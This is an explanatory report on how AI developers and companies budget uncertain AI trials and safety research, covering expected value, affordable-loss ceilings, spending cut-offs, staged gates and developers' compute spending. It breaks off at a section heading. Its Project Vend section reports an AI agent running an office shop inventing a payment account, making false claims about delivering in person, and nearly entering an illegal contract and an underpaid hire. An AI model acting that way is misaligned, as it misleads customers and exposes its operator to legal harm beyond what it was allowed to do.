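# How AI developers justify and cap spending on exploratory deployments and safety research when returns cannot be forecast

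## What is being paid for and why the returns cannot be forecast

AI developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend money on exploratory deployments and safety research without being able to predict the returns. An exploratory deployment puts an AI system to real but limited use, mainly to learn what it does and whether it is worth further spending. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and includes alignment (getting a system to pursue the aims its developers intend), monitoring, testing and security. Both activities compete for funds with capability research, which makes models more powerful, and with the cost of serving customers.

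Claude Code began as an exploratory deployment and became a large business. It is an AI agent, which means it takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as reading a programmer's files, editing them and running commands, instead of only answering questions. Anthropic released it early in 2025 as a research preview, a common label for a product still on trial. The whole company took in $376 million that quarter, according to Hindustan Times' *Don’t expect supersize profits from Anthropic any time soon* (2026). In the second quarter of 2026 it took in $11.6 billion, about 30 times as much.

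Anthropic's interpretability team does safety research. It studies the computations inside a model to find out why the model gives the answers it does, partly in the hope that developers could one day detect a dangerous aim before a model acts on it. The team needs salaries and computing time, and it has no product to sell. If its work prevents a disaster, the benefit will not appear in the company's accounts.

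### Return on investment, risk and uncertainty

Finance departments often judge a proposal by its return on investment (ROI), which is the gain minus the cost, divided by the cost. When the gain is uncertain, they use its expected value, which they calculate by multiplying each possible gain by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose an insurer is considering a $1 million trial of an agent that processes claims. The agent will save $10 million if it works and nothing if it doesn't. The vendor has installed it at 200 similar insurers and it worked at 40, so the insurer estimates a 20 percent chance of success. The expected savings are 0.20 × $10 million, or $2 million. The ROI is ($2 million − $1 million) / $1 million, or 100 percent. This trial will probably fail, but an insurer that ran many like it would roughly double its money.

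Now suppose that the agent is new and no insurer has used it. Informed people put its chance of success anywhere between 5 and 25 percent. At 5 percent, the expected gain is $500,000 and the ROI is −50 percent. At 25 percent, the expected gain is $2.5 million and the ROI is +150 percent. The trial breaks even at 10 percent, which is within that range, so the insurer cannot use the calculation to decide whether to run it. Economists call this situation uncertainty, using Frank Knight's 1921 distinction between uncertainty and risk, where the probabilities are known.

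The insurer can always supply its own probability, as many decision theorists would point out, but the ROI then depends on the range it assumes. If it treats every value from 5 to 25 percent as equally likely, it can use the midpoint, 15 percent, and get an ROI of 50 percent. A more pessimistic colleague who assumes a range of 1 to 15 percent would use 8 percent and get an ROI of −20 percent, and neither has evidence that would persuade the other. The $10 million is also a guess. The calculation also assumes that a failed trial loses only the money put into it, which may not be true for an agent that can delete records or make payments.

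### Why the payoff of a trial is hard to forecast

Developers learn much of what a system is good for only when people use it for real work. MIT NANDA's *The GenAI Divide* (2025), a study of corporate AI projects, describes a lawyer whose firm had spent $50,000 on a specialised contract-analysis tool. She kept drafting in ChatGPT because she found it better, although the tool's vendor claimed to use the same underlying technology. A forecast based on the model's abilities would have missed that difference. Those abilities also change during a trial. Mike Krieger, who heads Anthropic's Labs group, has talked about designing products for capabilities that are likely to emerge later, according to Big Technology's *Greg Brockman On OpenAI's Plan To Win*. Such a product can fail a trial in spring and succeed unchanged in autumn because the underlying model has improved.

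Costs are no steadier. Anthropic says its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost per task by about 40 percent compared with its predecessor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the rise in the hourly price of AI processors that year at about 30 percent by May. Neither figure is much use for predicting total spending without a forecast of how heavily people will use the system. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently doubled roughly every month, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, a rate that would produce a 64-fold increase in six months. Uber apparently spent a year's AI budget in four months and then capped use at $1,500 per employee per month, as Buntz reported in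 *Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (2026).

Adoption is the largest unknown, and the developers themselves misjudge it. Anthropic planned for roughly tenfold growth in 2026 but was on course for 80-fold, chief executive Dario Amodei told a developer conference. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* (2026) lists Claude Code among the main causes. As a result, customers ran into usage limits and outages, and Anthropic had to rent a data centre from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. The next forecast could be too high. Anthropic's growth slowed to about 45 percent in the third quarter, a third of the previous quarter's rate, and Hindustan Times reported that Meta and Microsoft, both large customers, were pushing their staff towards tools built in-house.

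### The MIT study and the 95 percent figure

One way to deal with uncertainty is to look up how often similar projects succeed. The most quoted figure of this kind comes from the same MIT study, which concluded that companies had put $30–40 billion into generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) and that 95 percent of organisations were getting no return. The study covers companies that buy AI tools or build them on existing models, not the developers of those models, but a developer's own trials depend on what such customers decide.

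The report's own note on method, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025), lists a review of over 300 publicly disclosed initiatives, interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, and survey responses from 153 senior leaders at four conferences. THE Journal's *Most Organizations See No Business Return on Gen AI Investments* (2025) gives the same account. Fortune (2025) instead described an analysis of 300 public AI deployments, a survey of 350 employees and 150 interviews with leaders, and many others repeated those numbers, including INSEAD Knowledge's *The Trap Behind AI Experimentation*. The report's note is the better authority, and it lists no survey of 350 employees.

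The more serious objections concern what counted as success. MIT NANDA counted a custom tool as successfully implemented if users or executives had said that it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or on profit and loss. This definition relies on what people said in interviews, and MIT NANDA describes its figures only as "directionally accurate". Paul Roetzer of the Marketing AI Institute thought another definition in the study was too narrow. It required measurable performance indicators after the pilot phase and an effect on ROI at six months. According to LeadDev's *If 95% of generative AI pilots fail, what’s going wrong?* (2025), Kevin Werbach, a professor at the Wharton business school, pointed out that the 95 percent figure appears in a single sentence with no explanation of how it was derived.

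The choice of denominator matters even more. By the study's count, 60 of every 100 organisations evaluated custom AI tools, 20 ran a pilot and 5 put a tool into production. The success rate is therefore 5 percent of all 100 organisations, or 25 percent of the 20 that ran a pilot. The podcast host Robert Wiblin made this objection, and added that the authors develop or sell the kind of technology that the report recommends as the remedy. The two rates are the ends of the range in the insurer's calculation, where a 5 percent success rate loses half the money and a 25 percent rate gains 150 percent.

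Other surveys do not narrow the range. The consultancy Capgemini found in 2023 that 88 percent of AI pilots failed to reach production, while S&P Global found in 2025 that companies had abandoned 42 percent of generative AI pilots; Fortune reported both. In a survey by Wharton (2025), three out of four leaders saw positive returns. These surveys asked different questions, so the same company could report abandoned pilots in one and positive returns in another. Many gains also never appear in company accounts. A procurement executive told the MIT researchers that a tool could speed up a team without affecting revenue or cutting any measurable cost, which left no way to justify it to the chief executive. The 95 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that AI trials fail, and better evidence that nobody has a reliable base rate to put into the formula.

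### Why safety research is harder still

The insurer will at least learn from its trial, within a year or so, whether the agent processes claims. Safety research succeeds when a harm does not happen, and a company cannot observe an accident it avoided.

Experience does little to show whether safety spending works. Suppose a safety team costs $50 million a year and is meant to cut the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident from 2 percent to 1 percent. If it succeeds, the expected saving is 1 percent of $10 billion, or $100 million a year, so the ROI is 100 percent, the same as in the insurer's first trial. But the chance of ten years without an accident is about 82 percent if the team achieves nothing and 90 percent if it works as hoped, so a decade without an accident would hardly help the finance department decide whether the money was well spent. In practice the record would be even less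 informative, because developers replace their models every few months and the old accident rate need not apply to the new ones.

Much of the benefit also goes to people outside the company (an externality), so it would not be included in the company's ROI even if someone could measure it. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the registration document for its sale of shares, explains that Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This gives directors a reason to count outside benefits, but not an estimate of their size.

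### Compute as a shared budget

Compute means the chips and running time that developers use to train, study and serve AI models, and it is the largest cost of a leading developer. Safety researchers need it too, because they test models by running them many thousands of times and train smaller models for experiments. Anthropic describes its compute in the filing as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware, and does not disclose how it decides the split. Albergotti (2025) reported in *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* that, at one group of Amazon data centres, Anthropic has used some of the chips for training in the evening and paused the training by day, when customers need more compute.

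The table gives the split that Tom's Hardware worked out from the filing. The figures for free access and for research are estimates.

| Anthropic's compute spending | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude (at most) | $0.12 billion | $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use (at least) | $1.20 billion | $5.93 billion |
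| Total | $2.33 billion | $8.95 billion |

Safety research is not listed separately; its cost is included in the $5.93 billion, along with the much higher cost of training new models. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly equally between research and serving users, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

Over a year or two, a developer can avoid the conflict by renting more chips, but in the short run its stock of compute is close to fixed. Anthropic books most of its capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and when demand outran supply in the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at considerably higher prices, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026) reported. Chip time that goes to a safety experiment is therefore unavailable to customers and capability researchers. While customers are queuing, each hour of it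 costs the developer more than its rent. Anthropic took in $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 on $2.38 billion of compute for paying customers, or about $6.80 for every dollar. The next dollar of compute might well earn less than this average, but the figure shows why people who sell the product and people who study its dangers want the same machines.

### The size of the sums in 2026

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company expected to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to News' *OpenAI to spend $50 billion on computing power in 2026* (2026). That is roughly triple its 2025 budget. One percent of the 2026 figure is $500 million, ten times the cost of the hypothetical safety team above. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch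 AI. The five technology companies that build much of the infrastructure (Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft) spent $230 billion on capital expenditure in the same quarter, more than double the year before, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

Developers' plans have changed almost as fast as their spending. OpenAI gave investors a compute target of about $600 billion in February 2026, and by July its presentation put the figure at $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported that the company was on track to burn $45 billion in cash during the year, more than forecast.

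Anthropic's commitments came to about $895 billion in an amended filing, with some $70 billion due within 12 months, while it held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Hindustan Times. Of an earlier total of $518 billion, Anthropic either cannot cancel roughly 80 percent or must pay for it whether or not it uses the capacity, as Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026) reported. The SpaceX agreement, which costs about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, is an exception because Anthropic can leave it on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

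## Setting a maximum loss for a trial deployment

An insurer that cannot forecast how much an AI claims agent will save can still decide how much it is willing to lose on a trial. Management scholars call this amount the affordable loss. The idea comes from Saras Sarasvathy, a University of Virginia professor who studies how experienced entrepreneurs make decisions.

### The affordable-loss rule

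Sarasvathy published the wider theory, effectuation, in 2001. Darden School of Business' *Effectuation* explains that she contrasted "causal" reasoning, in which managers use past data to predict outcomes, with the "effectual" reasoning of expert entrepreneurs, who rely on prediction as little as they can. An effectual entrepreneur starts with the money, skills and contacts at hand and works out what they could produce. The theory's investment rule, affordable loss, is to decide what you can lose and then find the best project you can run within that amount.

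*The Affordable Loss Principle* (Sarasvathy, 2006) describes someone considering leaving a well-paid job to start a firm. A causal planner estimates that the firm needs $2 million and will break even in two years. He has $250,000, so he sets out to raise the other $1.75 million before he resigns. An effectual planner decides that he could bear to lose two years and $250,000, since at worst he would have to look for a job again, and then designs a firm that fits within those limits. He needs to know his own finances and how badly he wants to try, whereas the causal planner needs facts about future sales and risks, which he does not control.

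Expected-return budgeting treats leaving a job to start a venture as a gamble, with probability p of earning a return R and probability 1 − p of losing the investment I. The planner should resign if pR − (1 − p)I is greater than S, the present value of his future salary. If he doesn't know p and R, he can't use the formula. Under the affordable-loss rule, he first sets I based on his own circumstances and leaves R unspecified. Sarasvathy accepts that hope of gain motivates people, but argues that a general belief that success would bring substantial gains is reason enough to act, without an estimate of their size.

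Under expected-return budgeting, a project team forecasts the savings and requests the amount the forecast justifies, so a more optimistic team gets more money. Under affordable loss, the finance department first sets an amount, and the team then designs a trial to fit it.

*Toward a theory of affordable loss* (Martina, 2019), a study of seven ventures on the Caribbean island of Curaçao, divides affordable loss into ability, the amount an investor could lose regardless of the project, and willingness, the amount the investor would risk on a particular project. An insurer might be able to absorb $20 million of failed experiments in a year but want to risk only $1 million on a claims agent. Martina also notes that people risk windfalls more readily than money they have set aside for something else. A company that has just raised capital may therefore accept a higher maximum loss than it would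 have a year earlier, even if the project is no better.

### Evidence for and against the rule

Dew et al. (2009) explain that the rule comes from studies of expert entrepreneurs. Such studies can show that experts reason this way, but not that this reasoning made them successful.

Direct tests have given mixed results. *A meta-analytic review of effectuation and venture performance* (Read, Song and Smit, 2009) pooled data on 9,897 new ventures and linked three of the theory's other principles to better performance, but found no significant link for affordable loss. Martina attributes the null result mainly to the older studies the review relied on, none of which had a clear measure of affordable loss.

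For *Get It Together!*, Smolka, Verheul and colleagues (2016) surveyed 1,453 student entrepreneurs in 25 countries and asked them to rate their ventures against competitors. Founders who paid more attention to affordable loss reported slightly worse performance after controlling for their other habits (a standardised coefficient of −0.06, against +0.21 for planning and forecasting). Their explanation, as Martina summarises it, is that ventures need committed resources to do well, so founders who concentrate on minimising losses hold them back. This is weak evidence against the affordable-loss rule because the effect is small and the simple correlation between affordable loss and performance was slightly positive, at +0.09. The rule is also mainly meant to limit the cost of failure, and a survey of running businesses would have missed founders who had lost their savings and closed down.

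Evidence from research projects inside companies is closer to the case of an AI trial and more favourable to affordable loss. *Corporate effectuation* (Brettel, Mauer and colleagues, 2012) studied 400 research and development projects to test whether effectual methods suit highly innovative work and prediction suits routine work. According to Martina, affordable loss was associated with greater efficiency in the highly innovative projects. *The effectiveness of effectuation* (Chen, Liu and Chen, 2021), a meta-analysis, found that effectuation generally improves firms' performance, with stronger effects in older firms and high-tech industries, but it covers the theory as a whole rather than affordable loss alone.

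The best experimental evidence concerns a rival method, in which founders write down a theory of why the business should work, derive predictions from it and test them, as scientists do. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) reports four randomised trials with 759 firms, in which some founders were taught this method. Those founders were more likely than the others to abandon their ideas, and more likely to make one or two radical changes of strategy rather than none or many.

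The experiments did not compare this training with affordable loss, and a company can use both. The ceiling limits what the insurer can lose on a bad agent. The insurer can also write down a prediction, for example that the agent will settle 60 percent of simple claims without correction by week six. If the prediction fails, the insurer has a reason to stop long before it reaches the ceiling.

### Working out the ceiling

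Suppose the insurer plans a 12-week trial in which the agent processes real claims. The insurer first lists everything it could lose, including things it won't be billed for. *Uncertainty Navigator*, a design challenge at the Technical University of Munich that applies affordable loss to corporate AI pilots, suggests budget, time, attention, reputation, data access and the patience of the company's leaders. Harm to customers and other outsiders belongs on the list too. The insurer then estimates a price for each item that can be priced.

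| Possible loss | Basis of the estimate | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Metered model use | About $33,300 a week for 12 weeks | $400,000 |
| Staff time | Five people for 12 weeks, at about $5,800 a week each | $350,000 |
| Repair | Reserve for reopening wrongly decided claims and restoring records | $250,000 |
| Ceiling | | $1,000,000 |

Model use is the least predictable of these costs. The provider charges by the token, a fragment of a word, and an agent can use many tokens on one task. Gerald Kane, who heads the University of Georgia's management information systems department, says in the university's *How to budget for AI innovation?* that AI providers moved corporate customers from per-user to per-use pricing within about six months. Under the old pricing, customers could calculate the bill in advance from the number of users.

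The maximum loss should include the time of the five staff, who could have been doing other work. This is easy to overlook because the insurer pays their salaries anyway. The repair reserve should be kept separate from the rest of the project's budget. If the team can spend it on more model use, the money may be gone when the agent makes a serious mistake.

The insurer cannot credibly put a dollar value on reputation or data, so it can set conditions on the trial instead. For example, it might limit the trial to claims below $5,000 or to customers who have agreed to take part.

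Next, the insurer compares the total with what it has decided it can afford. If it can afford only $700,000, it should shorten the trial or process fewer claims rather than raise the limit to fit the plan. It should also put the limit in writing before the trial starts, because a team that has spent $900,000 by week 11 will usually have a good argument for one more month.

### Cut-offs, alerts and the person who can stop the trial

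The insurer should name one person, and a deputy, who can end the trial immediately and without approval. The project's sponsor is usually a poor choice, since ending the trial early will look like the sponsor's failure.

Software can enforce the limit on model use with a hard cut-off, which stops the agent when spending reaches a set sum, or with alerts, which leave the decision to people. Alerts only work if people have enough time to respond. Suppose the insurer sets them at 50, 80 and 100 percent of its $400,000. If the agent spends about $33,300 every week, the alerts arrive at the end of week 6, during week 10 and at the end of week 12.

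Now suppose that weekly use doubles every four weeks, roughly as fast as OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has been growing. The trial spends $133,000 in the first four weeks and $267,000 in the next four, so the money runs out at the end of week 8. The 80 percent alert arrives during week 7, leaving the insurer little more than a week to decide.

A hard cut-off is therefore the better choice for an agent that works unattended and can spend money overnight. It should be set somewhat below the ceiling, because billing data can arrive late. In the eighth week of the fast-growing trial, a one-day delay would let the agent overspend by about $9,500. An agent stopped halfway through a batch may also have paid some claims without recording them, so the insurer should decide in advance how to finish or reverse such work. Alerts suit employees who use a tool at their own discretion, because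 they can tell whether a task is worth the extra money.

### Why a spending cap does not cap the loss

The insurer's apparent worst case of $1 million leaves out harm to people outside the company. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the agent will do $200 million of such harm, for instance by exposing claimants' medical records. The expected harm is 0.01 × $200 million, or $2 million, twice the ceiling. The worst case is a loss of $201 million. A cut-off on model use would not prevent this harm, because an agent could expose the records with a few cents' worth of tokens.

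Counting this harm also changes the ROI calculation. In the earlier example, the agent would save $10 million if it worked, so a $1 million trial broke even at a 10 percent chance of success. Adding the expected harm raises the cost to $3 million and the break-even chance to 30 percent, above the 5 to 25 percent that informed people thought likely. But the 1 percent chance of disaster is also a guess. If the agent had a 25 percent chance of success, the trial would break even at a 0.75 percent chance of disaster. If it had a 15 percent chance of success, the trial would break even at a 0.25 percent chance of disaster. Twelve weeks without a disaster would not show which of these chances of disaster was right.

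Under the affordable-loss rule, the insurer asks whether it could bear a loss of $200 million, and it does not need the probability to answer. If it could not bear the loss, it has to change the trial so that the harm cannot grow that large, by methods that a later section describes, or give up the trial. This is stricter than an expected-value test when disasters are rare, because an insurer that cannot bear the loss must refuse the trial whether the chance of disaster is 1 percent or 0.1 percent. The rule is also harder to apply than it sounds, because somebody has to think of a disaster before it can go on the list, and an imaginative manager could find an unbearable worst case for almost any trial. The insurer must still judge which disasters are realistic, and that is a kind of forecast.

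There is also a moral problem, because Sarasvathy's planner risks his own savings and time, while the claimants whose records leak never agreed to the risk. The amount the insurer can afford to lose is therefore the wrong measure of what it may risk on their behalf.

### Project Vend

*Project Vend* describes a 2025 trial in which very little money was at stake. Anthropic and Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems, let a Claude model run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the office chat system. It started with a fixed cash balance, and its instructions said it would go bankrupt if the balance fell below zero. Andon Labs played the part of the wholesaler, and the model's email tool could not send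 real emails. The starting balance therefore limited what the shop could lose by trading.

Claudius lost money. It passed up an offer of $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online. Its largest loss came from metal cubes, which it bought in quantity and sold below cost. It gave a 25 percent discount to Anthropic employees, who made up nearly all of its customers. When one of them questioned this, it announced an end to discounts but resumed them within days. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. On 1 April it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security staff.

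For the price of a few metal cubes and some staff time, Anthropic identified specific faults, most of which it thought it could fix. *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic's report on the second phase, describes how it used newer models, showed the agent what each item had cost and made it check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Weekly losses became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London. Anthropic still did not give the agent any means of payment, so a person had to approve each purchase.

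Some of the remaining risks were unrelated to the float. An engineer asked the shop to agree in advance on a price for onions to be bought in January. Claudius and a second agent, which acted as its chief executive, were ready to agree to a contract for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. A 1958 US law bans such contracts, and the agents dropped the plan only when another employee told them. Claudius also tried to hire a member of staff as a security officer for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The sums were trivial, but Anthropic would have been responsible for any breach of the law, and in both cases an alert colleague prevented one. A shop with customers outside the company could not have relied on them to catch such mistakes.

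### Uber's 2026 AI budget

Uber's 2026 budget for AI tools in software development did not limit spending, and the company used up the money by the end of April, three times as fast as planned. Uber had urged its staff to use the tools, Claude Code in particular, and ranked teams by use on an internal leaderboard, according to *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months* (Angelo, 2026). Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, was not surprised, because Uber would have set the budget in 2025, before anyone could have predicted how popular coding agents would become.

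Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, said in May that he could not connect higher AI use with more useful features for customers. He expected the company to start weighing the cost of tokens against the cost of engineers, according to IET's *Uber reconsiders AI usage as cost of tokens mount*.

Uber then set a separate monthly cap of $1,500 per employee on each AI coding tool, according to Bloomberg's *Uber Caps Usage of AI Tools Like Claude Code to Manage Costs* (2026). Willison calculated that an engineer with two tools could spend $36,000 a year, about 11 percent of the median pay of an Uber software engineer in the United States. IET puts the number of engineers at 5,000. If all of them reached the limit on two tools, Uber would spend $180 million a year.

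Uber had changed its arrangements by late August. Medisetty (2026), a senior engineer at the company, writes in *Running a Software Factory Efficiently at Uber Scale* that Uber wanted to avoid strict caps. Engineers now have one allowance for all the tools they use interactively, and autonomous agents have separate allowances. Engineers can always see the cost of each session on their screens. Messages go out at 50, 80 and 100 percent of expected spending, and a manager must approve a higher allowance.

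Uber also made each task cheaper. It sends simple work to less expensive models, limits how much text an agent carries from one step to the next, and lets agents write short scripts instead of handling every step themselves. In one test, writing a script cut a database query from 1.4 million tokens to 900 tokens.

Medisetty reports that weekly requests to agents grew 9.4-fold between February and August, while total AI spending has been roughly stable since April. Uber's chief financial officer also called spending "broadly stable", according to Constellation Research's *Uber controls token spend, outlines AI use cases*. The growth figure starts in February, however, so part of that growth took place while spending was still rising. The budget also ran out in April, and continued spending at about that level would have taken Uber far beyond its original budget for the year. The company therefore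 seems to have stopped the overrun from growing without reversing it.

Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said that costs per token had fallen because the company treated efficiency as "an engineering problem rather than a budget problem", and not because it had restricted access (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). His remark is hard to reconcile with the cap that Bloomberg had reported two months earlier. Without an uncapped group of employees for comparison, nobody can say how much of the saving came from the cap and how much from the engineering.

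Macdonald's question is also still open. Axios' *Uber cuts AI costs even as usage jumps* (2026) reports that agents are now responsible for more than 70 percent of the code changes that Uber's engineers submit, but that figure measures how much the company uses the tools, not what its customers gain from them.

### Starved projects, ignored upside and the sum of the ceilings

A ceiling can undermine a good project, because some trials produce no useful information below a certain size. If the insurer needs 50,000 claims to see how the agent handles rare cases, and the ceiling pays for 20,000, it will probably spend the whole sum without finding out. The team should therefore work out, before it starts, the smallest trial that could change the decision. If that trial costs more than the ceiling, the insurer can decide not to run the project or look for a partner to share the cost, as Sarasvathy's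 entrepreneurs do. It can also start with a low ceiling and raise it at a gate, a decision point where the project must meet stated conditions.

Kane believes that Uber's excess is unusual and that most companies experiment too little because their employees lack time and instruction. If he is right, many companies would gain more from freeing some staff time for trials than from lowering their spending caps.

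The rule also ignores upside, so two trials with a $1 million ceiling look the same under it even if one could save $10 million and the other $1 billion. Sarasvathy replies that a general belief in substantial gains is enough, but this explains only why someone would start a project, not how to choose between two. The entrepreneurs she describes choose partly by seeing who else will commit resources, and a company can similarly favour a trial for which a department offers its own staff.

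A rough forecast can help here too, as long as it does not set the maximum loss. The trial that could save $10 million breaks even at a 10 percent chance of success, and the one that could save $1 billion breaks even at 0.1 percent. A manager who cannot defend an exact probability may still be confident that the second trial's chance of success is above 0.1 percent.

Small ceilings also add up. If the insurer's departments start 20 trials with a ceiling of $1 million each, every manager can stay within the limit while the company loses $20 million. A second limit on the whole portfolio prevents this. With a portfolio limit of $12 million, the insurer can run 12 such trials, or more if they are smaller, and when a trial ends early, other trials can use its unspent money. Limits that nobody reaches also tie up money. Apple recently cut the daily AI allowance of some engineers from $300 to $200,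 according to *Apple Is Reportedly Slashing AI Budgets. Here's Why Employees Are Worried* (Shibu, 2026). According to ITPro's *Apple set to cap employee AI use amid rising costs*, many employees had not been using their full allowance, so the cut may have been meant to free money for other things.

If the trials failed independently, the insurer could reasonably approve 20 of them under the $12 million limit, on the assumption that they would not all lose everything. But agents that run on the same model may share its faults. Anthropic warned in its first report on the shop that failures could cascade if many agents tend to go wrong for similar reasons.

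The same problem is more serious for harm to outsiders. If each of the 20 trials has an independent 1 percent chance of doing $200 million of harm, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. If a shared fault would make all the agents fail together, the chance of harm is only 1 percent, but the harm would be $4 billion. The expected harm is $40 million in both cases.

A company running 20 independent trials a year would have to keep the risk of each to about 0.05 percent to hold the yearly chance of any such disaster to 1 percent. That is one-twentieth of the risk a single manager might have thought acceptable. Only someone who can see all the trials and refuse one that looks acceptable by itself can apply that limit.

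## Releasing money and access in stages

An insurer that has fixed its maximum loss on a trial can spend a small part of that sum, look at the result and then decide about the rest. AI developers do the same with access when they give a new model to a few organisations before they offer it to everyone.

### What it is worth to decide later

Suppose a project costs $10 million, has a 20 percent chance of paying $40 million and otherwise pays nothing. Its expected value is 0.20 × $40 million − $10 million, or −$2 million. A manager who has to commit the whole sum now should refuse.

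Now suppose the first $1 million of the budget pays for a test that shows for certain whether the project will work. The company spends the other $9 million only after a good result. It then has a 20 percent chance of gaining $30 million and an 80 percent chance of losing $1 million, so the plan is worth 0.20 × $30 million − 0.80 × $1 million, or $5.2 million.

The odds and the payoff are unchanged, but the plan is worth $7.2 million more because the company keeps its last $9 million in the 80 percent of cases where the project would have failed. Economists call the value of being able to decide later "option value", after financial options, which give their owners the right, but not the obligation, to buy something.

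Real tests make mistakes. If this one is right 80 percent of the time in each case, there are four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Probability | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The project would work and passes the test | 16% | +$30 million |
| The project would work but fails the test | 4% | −$1 million |
| The project would not work but passes the test | 16% | −$10 million |
| The project would not work and fails the test | 64% | −$1 million |

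Multiplying and adding gives about $2.5 million. Half of the projects that pass are bad, and the company still has a 16 percent chance of losing the full $10 million. Staging makes the maximum loss less likely but no smaller, so the company must still be able to afford to lose $10 million.

The plan's value falls to zero if the test is correct only about 61 percent of the time. The test must also come early, because if the company had to spend $7.5 million of the $10 million before learning anything, even a perfect test would leave it no better off than refusing.

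Staging is particularly useful when nobody knows the probabilities. This project needs a 25 percent chance of success to break even without a test, but about 3 percent with a perfect one. If the test is perfect, a manager who believes only that the chance lies somewhere between 5 and 25 percent can approve the first stage without a more precise estimate. With the 80 percent test, the break-even chance is about 10.5 percent, which falls inside that range, so the manager can't decide from the range alone. The manager may therefore learn more from asking how good the test is than from refining the forecast.

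### Writing a gate

A gate is when the company makes the later decision. It is useful only if the company writes down, before the stage begins, what evidence the project must produce, when the decision is due, who makes it, and what happens if that person does nothing.

The insurer could set a gate at the end of week 6, when the head of claims audit decides whether the agent may handle claims of up to $20,000 instead of $5,000. To pass, the agent must have settled at least 60 percent of a random sample of 1,000 simple claims without correction, and must not have paid anyone who was not owed money. If the head of audit has not decided within a week, the agent goes back to drafting decisions for staff to approve.

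A larger sample makes it less likely that an agent that should fail will pass by luck. An agent whose true rate is 55 percent, for example, has about an 18 percent chance of reaching 60 percent on a sample of 100 claims, but a chance below one in 1,000 on a sample of 1,000. Someone outside the project should draw the sample, because a team that chooses its own claims can choose easy ones.

The right pass mark depends on how much each kind of mistake would cost. In the $10 million project, wrongly continuing wastes $9 million, while wrongly stopping gives up $31 million, the $40 million payoff less the $9 million still to be spent. The company should continue if the chance of success after the test is above 9/40, or 22.5 percent. A gate that widens access needs a stricter standard because outsiders bear much of the harm from a wrong pass, and the developer may be unable to undo it, as when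 an agent exposes medical records.

If funding continues unless someone decides to stop it, a busy executive can keep a failing project alive for months by never discussing it. Stopping is usually the better default, although the insurer has to make sure customers with half-finished claims do not suffer.

AI developers have set conditions for developing and deploying models with dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels. A model with High capability could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open new routes to severe harm, so the safeguards must also be in place during development. OpenAI's own leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient, and "sufficiently minimize" leaves far more to judgement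 than the insurer's 60 percent.

### How gates fail

People find it hard to abandon something they have already paid for. Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer tested this in 1985 by asking people to imagine that they ran an airline and had spent $10 million developing a plane that radar could not detect. With the work 90 percent complete, a competitor began selling a better one. About 85 percent of respondents chose to spend the last 10 percent of the money. When another group considered the same spending with no mention of earlier investment, about 17 percent chose it.

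Late gates are weak because the decision should ignore money already spent, and little remains to be spent. If the company has spent $9 million of the $10 million, it needs only a 2.5 percent chance of the $40 million payoff to justify the last $1 million. A team that keeps underestimating its costs can make the same request every few months, and each request will look reasonable. The insurer can protect itself by putting its most informative test first and by treating any request beyond the ceiling as a new project.

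A company can also pass a gate by changing its criteria. In the 2025 revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and said it would handle the risk through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake given how persuasive language models were becoming. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke anonymously, thought the change reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before deployment. Both could be right, because a company should drop a test that does not measure anything, but dropping it without a better one also removes a reason to stop. Changes are easier to trust when the company announces them before it knows how its next model would have scored on the old test.

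Some tests are impossible to fail. A trial that passes if "users respond positively" will pass, because somebody always does. Requiring "no serious incident" is little better, because a trial with a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster will pass 99 times in 100. In the $10 million project, a test that every project passes brings the expected value back to −$2 million, though passing it may make the manager more confident.

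### GPT-2 in 2019

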